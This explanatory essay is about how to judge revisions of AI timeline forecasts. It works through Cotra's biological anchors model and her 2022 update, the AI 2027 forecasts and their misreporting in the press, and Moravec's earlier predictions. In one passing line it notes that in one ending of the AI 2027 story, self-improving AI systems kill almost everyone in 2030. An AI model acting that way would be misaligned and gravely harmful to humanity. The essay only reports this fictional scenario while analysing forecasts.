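# How to judge authors' revisions of their own forecasts of transformative AI

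## The forecasts in question and the ways a forecast can change

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Funders use timelines to decide how much money to put into reducing AI risks, and how closely to tie that money to today's companies and techniques. Several forecasters have changed their best-known timelines. Some moved to earlier dates, some moved to later ones, and some moved first one way and then the other.

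A revision here is a change that an author publishes to a forecast or model they published earlier. Readers can't tell from the new date alone whether events differed from what the author expected, the author found a mistake in the calculation, or the author only has a different sort of AI in mind now.

### Two forecasts and their authors

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* in 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, but she told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that her estimate of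 the computation alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She released the report as a draft, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) she warned that the numbers were still in flux and asked readers not to share its graphs on social media. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s but judged its headline date no longer plausible. Cotra had already reported in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she expected transformative AI considerably sooner than before.

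*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027. The systems then improve themselves until, about a year later, they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, who worked on the timelines modelling, is a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, and Alexander rewrote the story's prose. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published several supplements with the story, including *Timelines Forecast*, which contains a model that uses two separate methods to estimate when coding will be automated. In December 2025 the group published a replacement for that model in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it has updated during 2026.

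### What the dates refer to

Cotra's milestone is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To make this measurable, she specified a tenfold acceleration in growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five. Any kind of software that has this effect counts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is instead defined by ability, loosely as a program that can do everything a person can do, equally well. TAI could come without AGI, for instance if a collection of specialised systems together sped up the economy enough.

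People define AGI in so many ways that the AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word in its modelling. It uses narrower milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The coding milestone of the original AI 2027 model. |
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Somewhat weaker than SC; the group's main coding milestone since December 2025. |
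| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can run AI research without people, so that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the AI 2027 authors mean when they give a date for AGI. |

For any of these milestones, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over dates, meaning a chance of arrival by each year. In December 2025, for example, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The date at 50% is the median. The modal year is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, and in a lopsided distribution like Lifland's it often falls earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the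 remaining 47% thinly over the decades after, the modal year is 2027 and the median falls in 2030.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is a modal year. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the page in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can also run a model many times with randomly drawn parameters and take the median result, or run it once with every parameter at its median. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two results separately because they sometimes differ significantly.

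The forecasting models use a few quantities. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training uses ten times the computation and better algorithms make each unit three times as effective, effective compute rises thirtyfold. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person an hour. The AI Futures Project takes its time horizon data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

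### Story, model output and belief

AI 2027 published three sets of dates at once, and they differed. In the story, coding was nearly automated in early 2027. The model output, before any adjustment by the author, was a median for SC of 2027 by one method and 2028 by the other. The all-things-considered forecast is what an author believes after allowing for the model's known and unknown faults, and its median for SC was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland.

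The story was the hardest of these to change, for reasons Lifland gave in an interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team began drafting in early 2024, the story's schedule matched Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken extensive rewriting, so they kept the dates. The team added the timelines model late in the project and used it mainly to explain their reasoning. The story's dates are therefore better evidence of Kokotajlo's median in early 2024 than of anyone's median in April 2025, though the whole team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it.

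How far a forecaster's belief differs from a model's output is a matter of judgement and varies by person. A table in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives both dates for SC. Lifland's was 2028 in the benchmarks-and-gaps model and 2030 all things considered, while Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on that model with him, had 2027 and 2028. Lifland chose a later date mostly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes. A considered forecast can also be earlier than the model's output. In January 2026, Lifland's median was about a year and a half later than his model's output for AC, but about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI. He thought the model predicted too little progress after the coding stage because it leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

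In 2020, the results of Cotra's model were roughly what she believed, and she wrote no story. She added that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days, or if the question had been framed differently. So a small shift between two of her forecasts may not reflect any change in the evidence.

### Five causes of change

A published date can move for any of these reasons:

1. The author redefines the milestone. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project made AC its headline coding milestone in place of SC, and AC has a weaker efficiency requirement.
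2. New data alter a parameter. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, a successor to Cotra's, gave 2040 for AGI when he built it; with later figures for computation and algorithmic progress put in, the AI Futures Project found that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.
3. The author corrects a mistake. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the AI 2027 timelines model.
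4. The structure of the model changes. The group used to estimate the effective compute needed for AC from time horizons alone; in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it blended in two other methods, which use coding uplift and company revenue.
5. The author's judgement on top of the model changes. In mid-2024 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2038 to 2035, and he later wrote that he had forgotten why, beyond having spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

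A revision can replace much of the reasoning behind a forecast and barely change the headline. When the group blended its methods in 2026, its dates moved only slightly earlier. Redefining what is being forecast can also move the headline, even if nobody has changed their mind, and readers can easily miss this. In the same 2026 update, the group settled that its forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had previously implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Dates from before and after that clarification may therefore be answers to different questions.

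To judge whether the author should have seen a change coming, it helps to know not just its cause but also whether it corrected an error or responded to new evidence. An error is something the author could have got right with the information available at the time. New evidence is information that did not exist then or that the author could not reasonably have had. A new parameter value or a new structure can come from either.

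### An older case: Hans Moravec

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his forecast for human-level machines decades before Cotra wrote her report. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

The later date is right. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being by 2040, and the abstract of Moravec (1999), *Robot*, gives the same year. He had already given it in a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in its archive of predictions.

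The 2010 date is for a different milestone, the computing power that human-level AI would need. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. In November 1999 a member of an internet mailing list compared those dates with 2040 and concluded that AI had slipped by ten to thirty years in about a decade. Atkins (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, replied that a computer capable of running a human-level AI is not yet a human-level AI. Moravec clearly made this distinction himself. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) puts the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s, well before his date for the robots. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, also recalled that by the mid-1980s it had come to seem unlikely that AI researchers would get the supercomputer.

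For intelligence itself, the 1988 book's forecast, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, was "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means 2038, two years before the date Moravec gave in 1999. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) implies a larger slip, because it describes both books as placing humanlike performance forty years ahead, which moves the date back ten years in a decade. His forecast therefore slipped by between two and ten years, depending on the passage. The thirty-year slip comes from comparing a hardware date with an intelligence date.

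Even this modest revision combined several changes that the final date alone doesn't show. Moravec had worked out how much computing it takes to match the retina, and scaled that up to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second. For *Robot* he scaled by volume, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. He mentions no new finding about neurons, so this looks more like a correction than a response to new evidence. By itself it would have made the date later, because a tenfold higher target takes a little over three more doublings of computer power. But by his figures, the power that a given sum could buy doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s, so those extra doublings would take about three years instead of five. He also changed the machine from a $10,000 computer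 to a $1,000 one.

His bigger revisions came earlier. In the 1970s he argued that a crash programme to wire together a million microprocessors, for a few billion dollars, might produce a humanlike machine in ten years. No such programme appeared, and he lengthened his forecast to twenty years, assuming a multimillion-dollar computer, and then to forty, assuming a personal computer. Much of the added time therefore reflects the smaller budgets he assumed, not a change in his view of the technology.

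A forecast can seem revised when it has hardly changed. Moravec said in 2009 that closing the gap would take 20 or 30 years, and Grace (2015) took this as a lengthening of his forecast. The implied range, 2029 to 2039, is later than the 2020s forecast in his hardware paper. But it matches his forecast in *Rise of the Robots*, which was 30 or 40 years, if we count from 1999.

### What to ask of a revision

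Moravec's case raises most of the questions a reader should ask about a revised forecast. They work best in this order, because a mistake about the original forecast makes every later answer unreliable.

1. What did the author first forecast? This covers the milestone, the statistic (median, mode or something else), the layer, and any conditions.
2. What changed, why, and how much of the movement does each change account for? Where later data exist, do they support the reasons that the author gave?
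3. Was each change an error correction or a response to new evidence?
4. Over several revisions, does the pattern look like reasonable learning, or could an observer have predicted the direction of the next one?
5. How far should the reader's own view move?

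## Finding out what was originally forecast

A reader can measure a revision by subtracting the old date from the new one, but the result is meaningful only if both dates are answers to the same question. Both should refer to the same milestone and be the same statistic, because one person's most likely year and median can be years apart. Both should come from the same author and, if a model produced them, from that author's settings. They should also depend on the same conditions, since a date will be earlier if the author assumes nobody slows AI down than if the author allows for new laws or a shortage of money.

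When AI 2027's authors pushed their forecasts later, several news outlets reported a delay nearly three times as long as the change in the lead author's own forecast. The outlets were wrong, but the authors had presented their forecasts in a way that was easy to misread.

### The forecasts of April 2025

People who worked on AI 2027 held at least eight relevant forecasts when it came out.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Statistic | Date |
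|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the story | SC and AGI | Modal year | about 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | 2028 |
| Eli Lifland | AGI | Median | 2031 |
| Eli Lifland | SC | Median | 2030 |
| Time-horizon model, Lifland's inputs | SC | Median of model output | 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's inputs | SC | Median of model output | 2028 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model, FutureSearch's inputs | SC | Median of model output | January 2032 |
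| FutureSearch | SC | Median | November 2033 |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the timelines supplement but not the story. Most of the other dates come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification. A journalist could have called any of the eight dates "the AI 2027 forecast". The dates span more than six years, about twice the delay that followed.

The table covers two milestones, SC and AGI. SC is demanding because it requires that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Lifland forecast that AGI would arrive a year after SC.

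Dan Schwarz explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* why FutureSearch's dates were so much later. Its forecasters used the same two-step method as Lifland. They estimated when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks, and then added time for the remaining progress to a superhuman coder. They roughly agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic on the first step but allowed more time for the second: 11 months instead of 3 for handling very large codebases, 13.5 instead of 6.5 for lowering the cost and increasing the speed, and 14.7 instead of 4.3 for unforeseen difficulties. They disagreed most about work without clear instructions or automatic tests, for which they allowed 18.3 months instead of 4.5. Schwarz doubted that developers could train AI on a six-month task in much less than six months if people need that long to produce examples or check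 the results.

These differences add up to 39 months. Medians don't add exactly, but that is close to the 37 months between Lifland's model output, December 2028, and FutureSearch's. So the same model gave dates about three years apart depending on whose estimates went into it.

Even a co-author's summary of the gap between forecasts needs to be checked. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) described its forecast for a superhuman coder (SC) as about three times as long as the others'. That is true of the second step, which FutureSearch put at 57.5 months and the others at 18.3, but the ratio is less than two when measured from April 2025 to the two model medians.

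The year in the title is also closer to some authors' forecasts than to others'. Lifland gave the details in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, an early critical post. Each author of the story had a modal year for SC of roughly 2027 and gave at least about a 20% chance that SC would arrive by then. Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%, with a median in early 2028. The year in the title was therefore within months of Kokotajlo's median for SC but about three years before Lifland's.

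The modal year is a poor measure of how much a forecast has changed. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives 2028, 2029 and 2030 10% each, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades. The median is the end of 2030. If the forecaster then cuts 2028, 2029 and 2030 to 5% each and moves the difference to later decades, 2027 is still the most likely year. But the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 has fallen from 50% to 35%, and the median has moved well into the 2030s.

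### What the news outlets reported

At the end of December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its new model. Over the year its authors had moved their forecast dates later, which Kokotajlo attributed to better modelling and somewhat slower progress than expected. News outlets reported the change within weeks. The Guardian ran a headline about a leading expert pushing back the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised in its headline to reveal exactly how long people had left.

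The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that AI would learn to code autonomously in the 2030s instead of 2027, and that superintelligence would arrive in 2034. It put the delay at about three years, although its dates for superintelligence are seven years apart. TechCentral.ie made the same comparison. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) called 2027 a central estimate, but no author's central estimate was 2027 at publication.

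Inc.'s *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) got the event wrong as well as the statistic. It opened by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, but nothing like that happens in the story that month. Lifland told Filan that the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030, and they do so in only one of the two endings.

In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project sorted the errors into three kinds. The first was implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, which the group found in Inc., the Guardian and the Daily Mirror. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of SC ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so he was not confident about 2027.

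The second mistake was to compare the authors' old modal year with a median-based date from the new model. The group found this in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X. The Independent had the information to avoid the mistake, since it correctly described 2027 as the most likely year and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication.

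The third mistake was to confuse one author's parameters with another's. The model's website showed results for Lifland's median parameters by default, as stated in a note in the top left corner, but the same four newspapers implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. In January 2026 the two men's median dates for AGI were about four years apart, so confusing them could add more to the apparent delay than anything that happened in AI during 2025.

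### How much of the delay was real

The comparisons below show the effect of each mismatch. When a forecaster gave only a year, the AI Futures Project treats the forecast as the middle of that year, and the differences here are calculated the same way.

| Comparison | Old date | New date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports: modal year against model output with Lifland's parameters | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
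| Modal year against Lifland's AGI median | 2027 | January 2035 | 7.5 years |
| Modal year against Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
| Lifland's AGI median, old against new | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median, old against new | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |

Readers of the news reports would have concluded that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved back by seven years. His own AGI median had moved by about two and a half, so the mismatches account for nearly two thirds of the apparent delay. The comparison is rough because the 2034 date is for superintelligence, though in the story superintelligence follows AGI closely. A reader who took the year in the title as Lifland's original forecast would have found a delay of seven and a half years, but Lifland's forecast was already four years later than the title's on the day of publication.

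Kokotajlo's median forecast had been 2027 since late 2022. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo moved it to 2028, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. Anyone who treats the year in the title as the forecast at publication will overstate the later delay by a year and mistake this change for a reaction to events after April 2025.

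The remaining shift is still large. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was a little over three years away, and nine months later it was almost five years away. The newspapers were right that the authors had moved their forecasts noticeably later.

Mixing milestones can also make a delay look smaller. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) charts each forecaster's median for SC over time, and shows Kokotajlo's moving from 2028 to late 2029 by January 2026. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that late 2029 was Kokotajlo's median for AC, which is the easier milestone, so the chart understates how far Kokotajlo's median for SC had moved. Six months earlier, FutureSearch had collected the authors' newer statements and warned readers that these were not specifically about superhuman coding.

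### The dispute over the title

Critics argue that the forecasters invited the misreading. *Comments on AI 2027* calls the title very odd, because the published medians for a superhuman coder (SC) were 2028, 2030 and 2033. It argues that a warning with 2027 on it would look false just before people needed it. It also sees no reason to offer a single, highly precise story that the forecasters didn't think all that likely.

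The rest of the presentation supports this. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess" on its front page and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander used the words "we think" when summarising the scenario and put the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, in mid-2027. The main chart in the timelines supplement showed model outputs, which were earlier than the same forecasters' considered dates.

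The authors have replied in several places. Lifland argued to the critic that 2027 was about as justified as 2028, because every author gave 2027 a substantial chance and thought it roughly the most likely year. He pointed out that the forecasters with the 2033 median had not written the story. He also mentioned the caveats in footnotes and expandable boxes, and said a popular YouTuber had joked about how many there were. But he sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought it plausible that the team should have moved the story to a later date.

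He later told Filan that the team had written two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. He also said they had tried to pick the most likely timeline, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The team never settled exactly what the story was meant to represent. A story that took the most likely event at every point would contain too few surprises, and each specific detail they added made the whole story less probable.

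On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the modal year to the front page. They began it by saying they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, and linked to their latest forecasts. The note was online weeks before the newspaper stories, so reporters could have seen it. But it came more than seven months after publication and described the medians only as "somewhat longer", with no figures in the text.

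In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project maintained that comparing the old mode with a new median was wrong, but called the matter tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo has since written that, of the three titles he had liked best, only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better.

The authors are right about what they believed, as the published figures show, but the critics are right about what an ordinary reader would take away. Someone who sees a year in the title, a story that reaches superintelligence at about that time and the words "best guess" has little reason to look for a median in a footnote. The AI Futures Project was still writing this way in November 2026, when it published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The words "after all" suggest that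 2027 was the original forecast.

### The unstated condition

Forecasts with the same milestone, statistic and author can still differ in whether they allow for slowdowns. A forecast can be of when AI will actually reach a milestone, allowing for laws, political decisions and anything else that might delay it, or of when AI would reach it if developers went as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had not agreed on which they meant before August 2026, when the project settled on the second. It argued that this is more informative than trying to account for how likely various slowdowns are, and admitted that its forecasters hadn't thought much about the question before.

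Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without a government slowdown, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2035. The median is then the end of 2030. The forecaster also sees a 40% chance that governments impose a slowdown that delays AGI by five years. Including that possibility lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 50% to 30% (60% of 50%). The chance reaches 50% at the end of 2032, when the cases without a slowdown contribute 42 percentage points (60% of 70%) and the cases with one contribute 8 (40% of 20%). The forecaster can therefore give either 2030 or 2032 as the median, depending on whether the forecast includes a possible slowdown, while holding the same beliefs about AI and governments.

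Two years is most of the change in Kokotajlo's AGI median between April 2025 and January 2026. If a forecaster allowed for slowdowns in an old forecast and leaves them out of a new one, the new date will look earlier even if the evidence hasn't changed, and this can hide some or all of a real delay. The group did not say what each forecaster had assumed, so readers can't correct each forecaster's older dates. The problem affects the group's return to earlier dates in 2026, because the clarification came partway through it.

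Whether a forecast assumes full-speed development also affects comparisons between forecasters. FutureSearch gave research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention as reasons for its later dates. Some of the gap between its dates and those of a forecaster who assumed full speed may therefore reflect different expectations about companies and governments rather than a disagreement about the technology.

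A full-speed forecast estimates when AGI would arrive without a slowdown, which is useful to someone deciding whether to support one. A funder who wants to know how many years are left before AGI needs a forecast that allows for slowdowns, and has to judge separately how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. The assumption also matters when the forecast is scored, because if governments do slow AI down and AGI arrives late, the late arrival by itself won't show that the forecast was wrong.

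Checking an original forecast may require an archived copy of the page. The AI Futures Project edited its supplementary materials to match the condition it chose in August 2026, so they are now clearer than the version that accompanied the earlier forecasts. It also changed the default on the model's website to Kokotajlo's parameters after the newspaper stories appeared, so a reader checking the newspapers' figure of 2034 there will first see dates based on a different person's estimates.

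## Ajeya Cotra's 2022 revision, change by change

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave seven reasons for an earlier date and a few for a later one. Most of the seven change a specific part of her 2020 model.

### From brains to dates

To forecast when a developer could afford to train TAI, Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She gave the estimate as a probability distribution because the plausible amounts differ so widely. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes this distribution as the core of the model. The comment's author admired how openly Cotra set out her work but doubted that anyone should draw strong conclusions about dates from the model alone.

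Cotra built the distribution from biological comparisons, or anchors. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists four kinds: the computation done over a human lifetime, the computation done over the whole of evolution, the computing power of the brain, and the amount of information in the genome. All of them depend on an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the brain performs each second. The lifetime anchor comes to about 10^24 operations if a brain performs 10^15 a second for thirty years, or about a billion seconds. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems and is vastly larger.

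The anchor based on the brain's computing power matters most for the 2022 revision. Cotra set the size of the AI model from her estimate of that computing power. She then estimated the number of training examples using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs. To get the computation for training, she multiplied the operations the model performs per second by the number of examples and the seconds each example takes.

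She called the last factor the effective horizon length. When a language model predicts the next word, the training process can correct it almost at once, so its horizon is about one second. A model learning to master unfamiliar video games might have to play for hours before anyone could score the result. If a model performs 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^13 examples, training it takes 10^29 operations with a one-second horizon and about 10^33 with a three-hour one. Cotra split this anchor into short, medium and long horizons, which made six anchors in all.

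She then made three forecasts of what developers could afford.

The first was for hardware. She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 useful operations in 2020 and that this would double about every 2.5 years. *Trends in GPU price performance* supports that rate, finding that operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. One of its authors later warned that this measure ignores the lower-precision arithmetic that modern AI training uses.

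She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, which would require spending to double every six months. For later years, she worked backwards from 2040, in passages that Hadshar quotes. By then, a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train TAI. A whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run, so she allowed about $100 billion for the run. Spending would therefore double roughly every two years after 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's annual output, after looking at the Manhattan Project (about 1.7% of one year's output, spread over five years) and the Apollo programme (about 3.6%, over its four peak years).

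Cotra started her forecast of algorithmic progress from a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, arguing that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She had spent less time on this forecast than on any other part of the model, and Astral Codex Ten later found the predicted progress much too slow.

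The model multiplies these pieces together. If the trends continue, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10^19 operations in 2040, so $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30. If the requirement has also halved every three years since 2020, that is equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms. The chance that TAI is affordable by 2040 is the share of the distribution below that number. With Cotra's best guesses, the model gave about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

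On the same figures, with hardware and spending each doubling every 2.5 years and the requirement halving every three, the effective computation a developer can buy doubles about every ten and a half months. So any change that halves the estimated requirement brings the date forward by a little under a year, at least until spending reaches its cap.

The model's dates are sensitive to these growth rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and some of its questions resembled Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left the distribution of requirements unchanged. The median date moved to about 2090. Most of the difference came from the superforecasters' slower growth rates. Their answers implied that spending would double every 8.4 years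 and the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had used 2.5 years for both.

### The old forecast and the new one

Cotra's post gives enough figures to compare her two forecasts at four levels of probability.

| Chance that TAI has arrived | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast | Moved earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 years |
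| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 | 14 years |

Both columns are her all-things-considered forecasts.

She also raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and she compared the two figures to measure how strongly she had updated. She had singled out 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that there was more than a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years.

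Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Her odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) therefore rose from 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 to 0.35/0.65 = 0.538, a factor of 3.05. If the whole change had come from observation, Bayes' rule implies that what she saw was about three times as likely in a world where TAI comes by 2036 as in one where it comes later or never. But the change also reflected her own further thinking, so the factor of three doesn't measure how surprising the events of 2020 to 2022 were.

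Her probability of TAI by 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by a much smaller factor, 1.5. In 2020 she had put 15% of her probability before 2036, 35% between 2036 and 2050, and 50% later or never. In 2022 the shares were 35%, 25% and 40%. Half of the 20 percentage points she added before 2036 came from the period between 2036 and 2050, and the other half came from later or never. She had become somewhat more confident that TAI would arrive by 2050, and much more confident that it would arrive before 2036.

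In the 2020 report, Cotra did not try to model outside events that might halt normal AI research, so her forecast was conditional on no such event happening. A commenter on the 2022 post wondered whether the new dates had the same condition. The commenter argued that governments could easily control the few, very expensive factories that make advanced chips, and that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every timeline that left out regulation would look bad in hindsight.

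### The bend at 2040

Several commenters objected to how the new forecast spreads probability over time. Cotra assigned 15 percentage points to the four years from 2036 to 2040, or 3.75 a year, but only 10 points to the next ten years, or 1 a year. One commenter noted that if TAI had not arrived by 2040, these numbers would imply only a 20% chance of it arriving in the following decade, and expected to put the chance much higher in that case.

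Cotra agreed that the numbers might shift if she reflected more, but she defended the general shape of her forecast. She argued that spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low level, so each year brought a large increase in computation and a large chance of TAI. If that didn't produce TAI, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by sometime in the 2040s or 2050s and would find it hard to keep spending more, so progress would slow and the yearly chance of TAI would fall. Another commenter accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the slowdown will come, so averaging over the possible dates would give a smooth decline instead of a sharp bend at 2040.

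That reply seems right, and judging by Cotra's own model, the bend also seems too large. Her numbers imply that the yearly chance of TAI, if it hasn't yet arrived, falls by two thirds around 2040, from about 6% just before to about 2% just after. In the model, the growth in affordable computation slows by about a third once spending reaches its cap and grows only with the economy. The yearly chance also depends on the shape of the requirements distribution, so the two declines needn't match, but the slowdown in spending alone doesn't account for the drop.

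The median depends on how one smooths Cotra's probabilities. Drawing a straight line between 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 gives a median of about 2044. Keeping the 2040 median requires raising the figure for 2050, which the first commenter preferred. So a few years of the ten-year shift in the median depend on a smoothing choice that Cotra hadn't thought through.

Commenters noticed a smaller oddity in the early years of the forecast, which gives 10% to the period before 2026, only 5% to 2026–2030, and then 20% to 2030–2036. Cotra replied that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and that she was tempted to move the 10% date to 2027 or 2028.

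### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The most important was that she now thought a model could be transformative by automating most of the work in machine learning research and engineering. She expected this to lead quickly to better AI systems, which could automate the rest of science. In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research.

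She illustrated the effect with a hypothetical case in which human developers would need ten more years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they suddenly had AI developers that made the field progress ten times as fast, they would need only one year.

In 2022 Cotra kept the official definition of transformative AI that she had given in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), and she still forecast the same acceleration in growth. But she lowered the ability that she thought an AI system would need to cause that acceleration. She called this a lower bar, and of the five causes of change it is the closest to a redefined milestone. If her argument is correct, though, the world will change sooner, which would not follow if she had only redefined transformative AI as something easier to achieve.

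The argument depends on whether human labour is what limits AI research. One commenter doubted this because researchers also need computation, even for many small experiments and especially for work on the largest models. Suppose that 60% of the time on a research project goes on people's work and 40% on waiting for experiments to run. Making the work instantaneous would then speed the project up by a factor of 2.5, and Cotra's ten years would shrink to four instead of one. Another commenter accepted that AI systems could search through small changes to existing methods but asked why that should lead to explosive progress, since the large gains might need new learning algorithms.

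A third asked whether the ability to automate AI development wasn't the sort of "deep core of intelligence" that Cotra said she did not expect anyone to stumble upon. She replied that coding models could already automate a little of a researcher's work and that later ones would automate more. She thought this expansion might be rapid, but she didn't expect a long period of nothing followed by a sudden jump.

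Her next reason follows from the lower bar. In 2020 her median for the effective horizon length was several hours. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, and that developers would have to teach it to do so through meta-learning, which means training it on many examples of learning something difficult from scratch. Each example would take a long time, so the training would be very expensive.

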